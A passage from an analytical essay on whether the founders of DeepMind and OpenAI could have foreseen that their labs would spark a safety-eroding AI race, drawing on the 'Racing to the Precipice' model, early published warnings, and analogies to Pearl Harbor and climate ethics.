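Other evidence does suggest that by 2015 Hassabis wanted labs to coordinate. He announced that the heads of big technology firms would meet at New York University in January 2016 to discuss AI ethics, according to Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet*. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), he and his co-founders wrote that they had been arguing for years that AI safety deserved serious thought.

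The safety board's only reported meeting, in 2015, was supposed to be part of this effort. In Mallaby's account, it took place at SpaceX, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, later an OpenAI donor, heard DeepMind's plans. Hassabis felt that they then used what they had heard to double-cross him. This is Hassabis's side, retold by a biographer and then by a reviewer, and outsiders can't easily check it. If the meeting came after 24 June, when Musk agreed to Altman's outline, Musk was already helping to plan a competitor when he heard DeepMind's plans.

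Musk complained in February 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", by which he may have meant the same hope for a single project. A project that its expected leader sees as coordination can look like a takeover to everyone else. Hassabis could have foreseen that reaction by early 2014, when DeepMind's sale to Google disappointed two rich bidders. Musk had tried to buy the company, and Facebook had offered more money than Google. But DeepMind was more than three years old by then, and none of this shows what its founders could have known in 2010.

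Suleyman seems to have been less worried. In 2016 he said DeepMind's technology was decades away from the risks the board was meant to address, according to Nature World News (2016), which isn't a strong source. If he meant it, he had little reason to expect competition to make AGI labs careless any time soon.

The table sets out what the evidence shows about each founder.

| Founder | Expected rivals? | Expected his own lab to add to the rivalry? | Expected rivalry to make labs less careful? |
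|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Yes | No evidence | Partly: he expected groups to press on without a theory of safety |
| Hassabis, by January 2016 | Yes | No evidence about DeepMind | Probably, if Mallaby is right about the singleton |
| Altman, December 2015 | Yes | Yes, over staff, by launch day | No direct evidence |
| Musk, 2015–2016 | Yes | He wanted OpenAI to compete with DeepMind | No direct evidence about OpenAI |
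| Brockman, November 2015 | Yes | He hoped for the opposite | No direct evidence |
| Sutskever, January 2016 | Yes | No direct evidence | Partly: he saw that a careless rival might win |

### How competition can make careful people reckless

None of these founders had to work out the danger alone. In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice* with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shulman had questioned Legg's confidence in 2009. The paper presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which nobody wants a disaster, but competition can still lead every team to risk one.

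Several teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

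A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.5. Now one team cuts its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected value to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team can reason the same way, so both cut their precautions, and then cut them further.

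They stop when a further cut no longer pays. If there are n teams and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or full safety if the answer is 1 or more.

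In the example, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected value is now 0.25, half of what it was when both were careful. Neither team would gain by returning to full precautions alone, because it would then win only one time in eight.

If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives s = 1, which means both teams take full precautions and the danger disappears, even though there are still two teams and neither has become better at building AI.

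Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For two teams with µ = 1, their equations give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Competition is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to risk taking fewer precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions only if the runner-up is close behind.

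Adding teams makes a disaster more likely if no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own, or if every team knows everyone's. If each team knows only its own capabilities, adding teams can make a disaster less likely when winning depends much more on skill than on taking risks, because a weak team that took big risks is then less likely to win.

OpenAI's founders could have found some support for their plan in the paper. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims might reduce enmity, which is roughly what Brockman hoped to do. But they also recommended encouraging groups to merge, and OpenAI's founders were creating a new one. Someone who starts a lab because a rival's victory would be "really bad news" also begins with high enmity, with e close to 1.

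The model has serious limits, however. Its central assumption is that precautions always slow development. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that developers might need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator. In the model, the first AI also decides everything, and all the teams are equally hostile. The number of teams is fixed, so the model can't show whether founding one lab leads other people to found more. The percentages depend on values of µ and e that nobody can measure, so a founder who read the paper in 2015 would have learned how a race could become dangerous, but not how likely that was.

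### How much one more lab adds

In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about different approaches to building AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him hesitating just before he said the term, as if he had only then noticed that he was announcing his ambition. Two months later Ben Goertzel, Legg's former boss, explained in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that his company could still fund a little work on his AGI project through jobs that also required it to improve the software. DeepMind's competitors when it began were Goertzel's project, Numenta and Vicarious.

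People in the field also did not expect a wave of investment to change much. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that researchers asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference to imagine $100 billion in extra funding (a typo made it $1 billion for some of them). Their forecasts moved by only a few years. Anyone who believed that money would make so little difference had little reason to fear that a richer competitor would overtake them.

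In the model, a lone team has no reason to cut its precautions. If DeepMind was effectively alone in 2010, its founders did not start a race simply by entering the field, though they may have shown others that it was worth entering.

How much risk OpenAI added in 2015 depends on how many teams were already competing. With µ and e both 1 and all capabilities unknown, a second team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, and a third raises it to 67%. A sixth team raises it only from 80% to 83%. OpenAI therefore added little risk if Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all competing to build AGI before December 2015, but it may have started a race if only DeepMind was serious about AGI.

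A careful founder could have defended either a high or a low count of rivals racing to build AGI. The big companies were spending heavily on AI, and Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind. But Hassabis reportedly turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, which suggests he wasn't racing to build AGI.

OpenAI's founders might say that they were too far behind to put pressure on anyone. Musk's launch-day email supports that, and so does the model, in which a leader with a big enough lead takes full precautions. But the founders didn't plan to stay behind, because to be a counterweight to Google, OpenAI had to get close enough to give Google a reason to hurry. In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so it falls as the runner-up catches up.

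This consequence was foreseeable in 2015 without a mathematical model. The forum post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* had already raised the concern that a $15 million investment in Vicarious might set off $450 million worth of similar projects. The pledges OpenAI announced were about 67 times as large as that investment.

### What the founders should have known about rivals

The founders of both labs can't claim they didn't expect rivals, since Altman and Musk made their plans with one in mind and Legg had predicted many. But no surviving document from before December 2015 shows a founder of either lab predicting that his own lab would make others less careful. On the strictest view of ignorance, people are to blame only for what they knew or knowingly avoided finding out, so the lack of such a prediction is nearly a full defence.

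It is a poor defence under the standard of reasonable inquiry, at least for OpenAI. Armstrong and colleagues' paper was eight pages long and free to read. According to a reader's comment on the email archive, Altman and Musk both met Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote it, at least once in 2015. The founders could also have asked Hassabis what he thought of the plan. Asking might have led him to start poaching their staff sooner, but he did that before the launch anyway, and within weeks he explained his objection to Musk unprompted. His answer would have shown them that people who had thought about the subject considered a race a real danger, though not how likely one was.

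The same inquiry in 2010 would have found very little. The model didn't exist yet, the other AGI projects were tiny, and the clearest prediction that the field would become crowded was Legg's own. DeepMind's founders should have expected competition eventually, but it is much harder to show that they should have expected their small company to cause it.

Expert opinion doesn't settle whether the founders could have predicted how labs would compete. The surveys covered when AGI would arrive, not how labs would treat each other. By the time OpenAI launched, any machine-learning researcher could see that companies were competing fiercely for staff. In February 2016 Brockman gave Musk a list of rival offers, including one from Apple of $550,000 in cash, which Brockman called "a bit desperate". But fierce hiring is normal in a growing industry, and a typical researcher would not have concluded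 from it that safety was about to suffer.

Armstrong and colleagues, who were among the best-informed people, understood the mechanism in 2013 but gave no probability that it would operate. It would be unfair to expect Brockman or Sutskever to have known more. But Musk had the best chance of any OpenAI founder of predicting how DeepMind would react to a second lab, because he had tried to buy DeepMind and, by Mallaby's account, had heard its plans at its safety meeting.

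## Whether published warnings set the standard for what founders should have known

Musk may have learned DeepMind's plans from the inside, but anyone could read what had been published about AI races. A published warning does not by itself show that the founders should have known about the danger, though critics sometimes argue as if it does. People publish warnings about many dangers, and most of those dangers never happen. A warning can still raise the standard for a particular founder if it reached him in time and gave him a good enough reason to act.

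### The warnings by date

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) compared software as capable as skilled humans with nuclear weapons, at a time when people disagreed about whether regulation could slow the development of such software. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Scott Alexander posted *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog six days after OpenAI's launch. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) considered what might happen if labs publish their code and ideas. In January 2017, researchers and entrepreneurs met at Asilomar in California and drew up a list of principles (Future of Life Institute, *FLI January 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). The fifth of these *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) is about races between AI developers.

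| Date | Warning | What the author expected | In time for DeepMind? | In time for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Shulman | Change too fast for people to supervise, with competition between countries as an obstacle to regulation | Yes | Yes |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Projects that fear being overtaken put less effort into controlling their AI | Too late | Yes |
| 17 December 2015 | *Should AI Be Open?* | A careless developer beats a careful one, especially if the careful one publishes everything | Too late | Too late, by six days |
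| 2016 | Bostrom on openness | Openness brings labs closer together, until the leader can't afford to pause | Too late | Too late |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principle on races | No forecast, only advice that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Too late | Too late, by 13 months |

Three of the five warnings therefore can't count against the decision to found either lab, though they can count against what the labs did later. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman could have read only the first warning before they founded DeepMind.

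Later warnings fit what critics now say more closely than earlier ones do. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* fits almost perfectly. It argues that however dangerous DeepMind was without an arms race, a credible close competitor makes it more dangerous. But the post cites Bostrom's paper on openness, so it came after OpenAI had already become that competitor. Someone who reads all these publications together today can easily assume the early ones were as precise as the later ones.

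### When a warning should bind

A warning should change what we expect of a founder if it passes five tests:

1. It reached him before he acted.
2. It described the kind of harm that followed.
3. It came from a source he had reason to trust.
4. He could tell it apart from false alarms at the time.
5. It pointed to something he could do.

Suppose the woman who leaves her bicycle on the stairs finds a note under her door from a neighbour who tripped over it last night and asks her to keep it in the basement. That note passes every test. If the city sends every household a leaflet about the thousands of people who fall on stairs each year, the leaflet also reaches her and comes from a better source, but it isn't about her bicycle.

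The first test can be relaxed if the standard is constructive knowledge, because a warning that the founder would have found by looking then counts as much as one he read. But evidence that he read it makes it unnecessary to argue about how hard he should have looked, and there is such evidence for Altman.

### What Altman had read

Early in 2015 Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen on this topic". He also called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that superhuman machines would be very dangerous but were far off or would never arrive. Musk had recommended the same book on Twitter in August 2014. So at least two of OpenAI's founders knew the most important of these warnings more than nine months before the launch. This doesn't show that Brockman or Sutskever had read the book.

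The first post is about what a machine might do, such as wiping people out while pursuing an unrelated goal. The second, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, comes closer to describing a race between developers. In this post, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March, Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first such system would be very important. He therefore already had several developers in mind and cared which of them finished first.

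He also wanted the law, beyond a certain point, to require precautions such as computers with no outside connection and third-party code reviews. He would hardly have asked for this if he had expected every company to take them anyway.

But he discussed competition mainly as something between countries. Some people worried that regulation would let another country build the first system, and he answered that American companies had a huge head start. He doesn't seem to have considered in the post how those companies would affect each other, though three months later he proposed starting another one.

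Altman had received the warning and accepted much of it. That doesn't show he had concluded, as his critics do, that starting another lab would make the existing ones less careful.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

The best evidence that a warning reached several founders at once is an email exchange about Alexander's essay, timestamped in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay at 10:12 US Central time (8:12 in California) and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman at 8:18. Sutskever answered at 9:06, and Musk agreed with him at 9:11. If the later times are Californian, the recorded discussion took 59 minutes. The next email in the archive is from late February.

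Sutskever answered only the first of the two arguments in Alexander's essay. It concerns a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman so quickly that nobody has time to react. In Alexander's illustration, a program is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. If Dr. Good also publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the research as well. Sutskever proposed to solve this problem by sharing less later on.

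Alexander's second argument was about competition. People in the field had given him the impression that several teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. He feared that competition for speed was becoming so intense that careful developers would have to give up every other value to keep pace. Sutskever didn't mention this in his reply.

OpenAI confirmed the central part of the exchange in March 2024, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. It quoted Sutskever's sentences about becoming less open, and Musk's one-word agreement, to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* gives the same date for Sutskever's email. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with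 recruitment. The remark shows that, three weeks after the lab's launch, competition for staff was already influencing what it published.

This evidence shows that once the founders had a warning, they accepted the part about openness but postponed acting on it. It does not prove what they knew on 11 December.

OpenAI's founders had also thought about misuse before anyone wrote to them. In an interview that Alexander quotes, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI might empower a "Dr. Evil", and Musk said that the founders had debated this "quite a bit". Altman answered that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought they should have worried more about people who couldn't control their AI than about a Dr. Evil who could.

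Alexander's 2015 essay is fairly charitable to the founders. He hoped that they were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't. He also thought that OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", an attempt by a Dr. Good to catch up in a race that had already begun. In 2023 he described OpenAI's founding as the event that ended the hope of leaving DeepMind alone to go slowly. Both accounts can be true if other companies were already hurrying and OpenAI made them hurry more. But he wrote the 2015 account without knowing about ChatGPT, and in it much of the race predates OpenAI.

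### Applying the tests

| Warning | Reached a founder in time? | Right kind of harm? | Trustworthy source? | Distinguishable from a false alarm? | Something to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | No evidence that it did | Partly: mostly about governments | Only to a small circle | No | Little, for a start-up |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Altman and Musk, yes; DeepMind, no | Yes, in general terms | Yes, though many disagreed | Partly, by late 2015 | Yes: collaborate early |
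| *Should AI Be Open?* | Only for later decisions | Yes, on openness and on speed | Mixed | Partly | Yes: publish less |
| Bostrom on openness | Only for later decisions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes: choose what to publish |
| Asilomar principle | Only for later decisions | Yes, but with no forecast | Yes | Not applicable | Yes: agree on safety standards |

Only the first row matters for DeepMind's founding. Shulman questioned Legg about his forecasts in the comments on Legg's blog in December 2009, so Legg could easily have asked him about races. Shulman's answer is easier to guess from a later summary. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) expected that a government might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain a few months' lead, let its software design better software, and end up many technological generations ahead of its rivals. They also expected that racing governments would trade safety for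 speed, and that those with the most "cavalier attitudes" to risk would tend to take the lead.

That describes the mechanism well but names the wrong competitors. One reader immediately asked in a comment whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too. Under the rule in *Hughes*, the mistake might not matter, since careless racing is the same kind of harm whoever is racing. It matters more for the fifth test, because Shulman and Armstrong discussed treaties and how to verify them, which were not available to three men starting a company in London. In May 2015, when Altman first wrote to Musk about the lab, he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and nothing suggests that he had seen the phrase used as a warning.

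*Superintelligence* does better on most tests. Bostrom was an Oxford professor, and his book was a Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He wrote about rival projects of any sort and gave practical advice. *Superintelligence 28*, notes from an online reading group, summarises that advice as starting to collaborate early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, and adopting a "common good principle", under which people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

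OpenAI's founders could reasonably have thought they were following that advice. They announced a nonprofit to benefit humanity and promised to collaborate freely. But they skipped the difficult part, which was getting the leading lab to agree to anything before they started competing with it. Readers also drew other lessons from the book. In *Superintelligence*, his review of the book, Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation, perhaps with research restricted to a small, government-approved group. Someone who read it that way might have come away more worried about regulation than about competition between labs.

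Alexander was a blogger without any expertise in AI, so his essay might have been easy to dismiss on its own. Hassabis's endorsement made it harder to dismiss, because he knew more about building AI than almost anyone. But he also ran the lab that OpenAI had set out to challenge, so he may also have had a competitive reason for asking it to publish less.

Bostrom's paper on openness is the most useful of the five to a lab. He reasoned that if all labs have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, so more of them will be near the front. If it takes six months to design and test a way of controlling an AI that otherwise works, a developer with a year's lead has time to do it, but one with a month's lead will probably be overtaken by a developer that skips this work. Bostrom therefore separated openness about safety methods and goals, which he thought plausibly good,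 from openness about source code and science, which could make the race tighter. He also answered the founders' hope that many AIs would keep each other in check, arguing that the AIs might all have the same flaw if labs all copy the same published design.

He thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for comments, so the paper reached DeepMind's founders six years after they started the company. He did not thank any of OpenAI's founders.

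By August 2017, the Future of Life Institute counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories of the Asilomar principles, so the source was clearly credible. Musk and Hassabis had both spoken at the Asilomar conference. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) explained the race principle in terms of companies seeking money, prestige and market power. After that, founders had no excuse for still thinking of racing as a problem for governments.

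### Pearl Harbor and the case against a benchmark

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to expect the Japanese attack of December 1941, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September 1941 Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. That now looks like a plan for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was collecting information about ships in other ports too, and other signals pointed to attacks on Malaya, the Dutch East Indies or the Soviet Union. The army in Hawaii had also gone on alert in June 1940 for a raid that never came.

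The commanders in Hawaii even had an accurate prediction. In March 1941 two senior air officers, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, reported that an attack would most likely come from aircraft carriers, probably at dawn. Both men were experts, and their report reached the right people and described the right harm. They recommended daily patrols in every direction but admitted that Hawaii had enough planes and crews to sustain them only briefly.

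A founder in 2015 was also hearing warnings about mass unemployment, terrorists with AI, and one company controlling everything. Even the phrase "AI arms race" usually referred to weapons, not to competition between labs. Musk and Hassabis both signed an open letter that July against an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the Asilomar principles still treat that subject separately from races between labs. The five warnings look like a clear series only because someone who knows what happened has picked them out from the rest, much as the memorandum in the drawbridge experiment looked damning only after the flood.

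AI also had a long record of false alarms. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. An even closer precedent was the race with Japan, which in 1982 began a ten-year "fifth generation" computer project that was supposed to produce intelligent machines. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might come to dominate computing, and the American and British governments paid for programmes of their own. The project ended in 1992 without achieving its main aims. Anyone who knew this history had reason to be sceptical when someone announced another AI race.

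The early race theorists had little evidence either. Shulman and Armstrong admitted that one can learn relatively little from the nuclear race about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to make that choice.

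Most experts weren't worried. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, wrote that many senior intellectuals still didn't know about the recent work on superintelligence, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* noted how little mainstream computer scientists seemed to have engaged with it. In 2016 Zuckerberg, whose company had one of the leading AI labs, called Musk's fears "hysterical". This lack of concern helps excuse an ordinary researcher who ignored the warnings, but not Altman, who had publicly called that kind of dismissal sloppy and dangerous.

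People who worried about AI gave conflicting advice, at least on openness. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the public should demand open-source AI and oppose large secret projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that even the AI safety community was divided, and that many people in it were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. A founder who wanted to follow the warnings would have had to choose between them.

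These objections defeat the rule that a founder should have known whatever anyone had published. They also defeat the weaker claim that *Superintelligence* gave Altman knowledge of a coming race. The book gave him a plausible mechanism for one, but no estimate of how likely that mechanism was to operate.

### Why asking was still owed

A plausible mechanism is enough to make a question worth asking. The woman with the bicycle has reason to check how wide the stairs are even without proof that her neighbour will fall.

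At the end of his second post, Altman thanked Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran MIRI), Holden Karnofsky (who had co-founded GiveWell), and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading drafts. All three had thought about risks from AI and were already answering his emails. Over the next nine months, he could easily have asked them what DeepMind and Google would do if a second lab appeared with a billion dollars behind it. If he did, no record of it has come out.

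Conflicting advice would have been a reason to plan for more than one result. Wohlstetter drew a similar lesson from Pearl Harbor. She thought that nobody could count on a clear warning, and she wrote of certainty that "our plans must work without it". Her book is therefore a good defence for founders who failed to predict a race, but it does little to defend those who had no plan in case one began.

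Asking might not have stopped Altman, however. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. Karnofsky's grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, promised it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Either man might still have objected in 2015, since helping to steer an existing lab is different from advising someone to start one. But the people Altman was most likely to consult don't seem to have thought the project indefensible. The most likely benefit of asking was a better plan. Altman might, for example, have approached Hassabis before the launch, or set a rule about what to publish before recruitment depended on publishing everything.

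The duty was lighter for DeepMind's founders. Legg expected many groups to work on AGI, and he knew at least one person, Shulman, who was writing about arms control and whom he could easily have emailed. But Shulman's answer would mostly have been about governments, and Legg would have had to work out for himself how it applied to a company with no product and hardly any rivals.

### The climate comparison

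Climate ethics has something close to the benchmark that critics of the founders want. Philosophers debating who should pay for past emissions often say that early emitters had "excusable ignorance", because they couldn't have known that burning coal and oil would warm the planet. Many say this excuse ended around 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report. Peter Singer uses that date in *One World* (2002).

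The choice of 1990 is partly a convention. Svante Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and scientific advisers warned the American president about it in 1965. But 1990 is a sensible date because several hundred scientists from 25 countries helped write or review the IPCC's report that year. Governments had set up the panel to tell them what was known, so ministers could not later dismiss its warning as coming from an unofficial source. The scientists expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued as usual, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C.

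Nothing comparable existed for AI in 2010 or 2015. The first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led with the backing of about 30 countries, came out in January 2025. January 2017 is a better candidate than any earlier date for the point after which no founder of an AI lab could claim ignorance of racing, and both labs were well established by then.

Someone who knows more than the public can lose the excuse of ignorance earlier, and Exxon is the standard example. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected every projection they could find that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them accurately predicted later warming, depending on the test. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections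 of academic and government researchers. Their average "skill score" was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no change. Meanwhile, the company's leaders were telling the public that the science was too uncertain.

Like Exxon, Altman can't claim to have been as ignorant of the danger as the general public. But Exxon's scientists had quantified the harm their own product would help to cause. The released emails contain no forecast of how OpenAI would affect its rivals, and Legg's numerical forecasts were about when AGI would arrive. Altman also published his fears under his own name, whereas Exxon's executives cast doubt on their scientists' findings. The decision to found OpenAI therefore has no equivalent to one of the worst parts of the case against Exxon, that it misled people about a danger it understood.

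Warnings about climate change also differ from warnings about AI labs because they rest on physics. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way whatever anyone believes, so scientists could test their models against decades of measurements. Google's response to a new lab depends on what a few executives expect the lab to do, and nobody can rerun events to test a prediction about it.

The comparison with Exxon is fairer for decisions made after the labs were founded. Exxon kept selling oil after 1977 as the evidence accumulated, and each year it had less excuse. OpenAI's leaders also kept making decisions about what to publish, whom to take money from and when to release a product, and by early 2017 every warning in the table was available to them. A critic who wants to rely on those warnings would do better to start with the decisions made from then on than with the founding in December 2015.

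Critics could also choose their evidence as Supran and his colleagues did, by counting the company's bad projections along with its good ones. Their percentages are meaningful because they included both. A list of five warnings about races leaves out everyone who expected AI labs to share their work, run out of money or fail. Without those forecasts, nobody can say how good the forecasters of 2015 were.

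## Whether founders who foresaw a race were wrong to go ahead

People can agree about what the founders foresaw and still disagree about whether they did wrong. Suppose someone found an email from November 2015 in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would push Google to take less care. That would settle what he knew, but he might still have been right to go ahead. A surgeon knows that some of her patients will die during surgery, and we don't blame her if the operation was their best chance.

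### Three verdicts

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think the founders knew enough and are to blame. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that almost everyone running a leading lab had seen the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal. They know this because they "spoke to many of them beforehand". They compare the labs with bridge builders, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, which is at least 10,000 times the bridge builders' limit.

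Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these founders repeated the arguments without ever really expecting the world to end, which makes it less clear how much to blame them. On the strictest view of ignorance, all blame must trace back to a wrong done knowingly, so founders who didn't quite believe the warning would partly escape blame. FitzPatrick could still blame them for not thinking it through. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that people who genuinely understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies". This claim is hard to test, because they seem to treat starting a company as proof that someone didn't understand. A founder could also have accepted that superintelligence might be lethal without realising that his own lab would make other labs hurry.

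A second verdict is that the founders could not have known enough. Some of what Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram supports this, though he hasn't defended himself in quite those words. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he said that language turned out to be "a lot easier than we were all expecting". DeepMind's researchers had thought they might need up to three more breakthroughs. They already had systems comparable to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it, but they were so aware of the flaws that they didn't realise how useful people would find such systems.

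This is a good excuse for not predicting when the commercial race would start or that a chatbot would start it, but a weaker one for not expecting commercial pressure at all. Hassabis also said he had wanted the last stages of AGI research to resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best scientists working together and taking perhaps a decade or two longer. If he wanted that at the time, he already had some idea of what competition could do. The verdict fits DeepMind's founders in 2010 much better than OpenAI's founders in 2015, who had a rival in mind from Altman's first email.

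Others think the founders saw the danger and reasonably judged a careful lab better than the alternative. Amodei gives the clearest recent statement of this view, though he was defending Anthropic rather than either of the older labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that refuses to build AI either denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be reckless. Anthropic tried a middle way by building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks it depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it.

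Altman's version is more about power than care. УНІАН's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on his October 2026 interview with POLITICO, says he would find it completely unacceptable for a single lab to have the most powerful models and decide who could use them. OpenAI's founders made much the same argument to each other in 2015 and 2016, so he didn't invent it afterwards to excuse the race.

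Musk gave only half of this defence in June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He didn't claim there that he would be more careful than whoever took his place. Without that claim, he can show at most that his joining made no difference.

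### Someone else would have done it

Let r be the chance that somebody else would have filled the founder's place if he had stayed out. Let f be the risk of catastrophe that the founder's lab adds, and g the risk that the replacement's lab would have added. If he goes ahead, he adds f. If he stays out, the expected addition is r × g. Founding the lab therefore makes the world safer only if

f < r × g.

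Suppose the founder's lab would add 2 percentage points of risk.

| Chance of replacement (r) | Risk the replacement would add (g) | Expected risk if the founder stays out (r × g) | Effect of founding the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 points | 2.4 points | Lowers the risk by 0.4 points |
| 60% | 3 points | 1.8 points | Raises it by 0.2 points |
| 80% | 2.25 points | 1.8 points | Raises it by 0.2 points |
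| 95% | 2.25 points | 2.14 points | Lowers it by 0.14 points |
| 100% | 2 points | 2 points | None |

An honest person could defend any of these rows. A founder who adds a third less risk than his replacement needs r above 67%, and one who adds only a tenth less needs it above 90%. He also has to estimate how careful he will be, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who start bold companies tend to be optimistic about how things will go. If the founder in the top row really adds 2.5 points of risk instead of 2, he makes the world more dangerous while believing he has made it safer.

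Founders can defend going ahead by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. That defense should count for less if it would have taken someone else five more years and researchers would have used that time to learn how to make AI safe.

The formula also assumes that the founder takes a place the replacement would otherwise have filled. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagined an unemployed chemist called George who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought it was far from obvious that George should accept, because saying he should gives too little weight to his deepest commitments. But George would at least keep his rival out of an existing job by taking it, whereas a person who founds an AI lab adds a lab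 without displacing anyone else.

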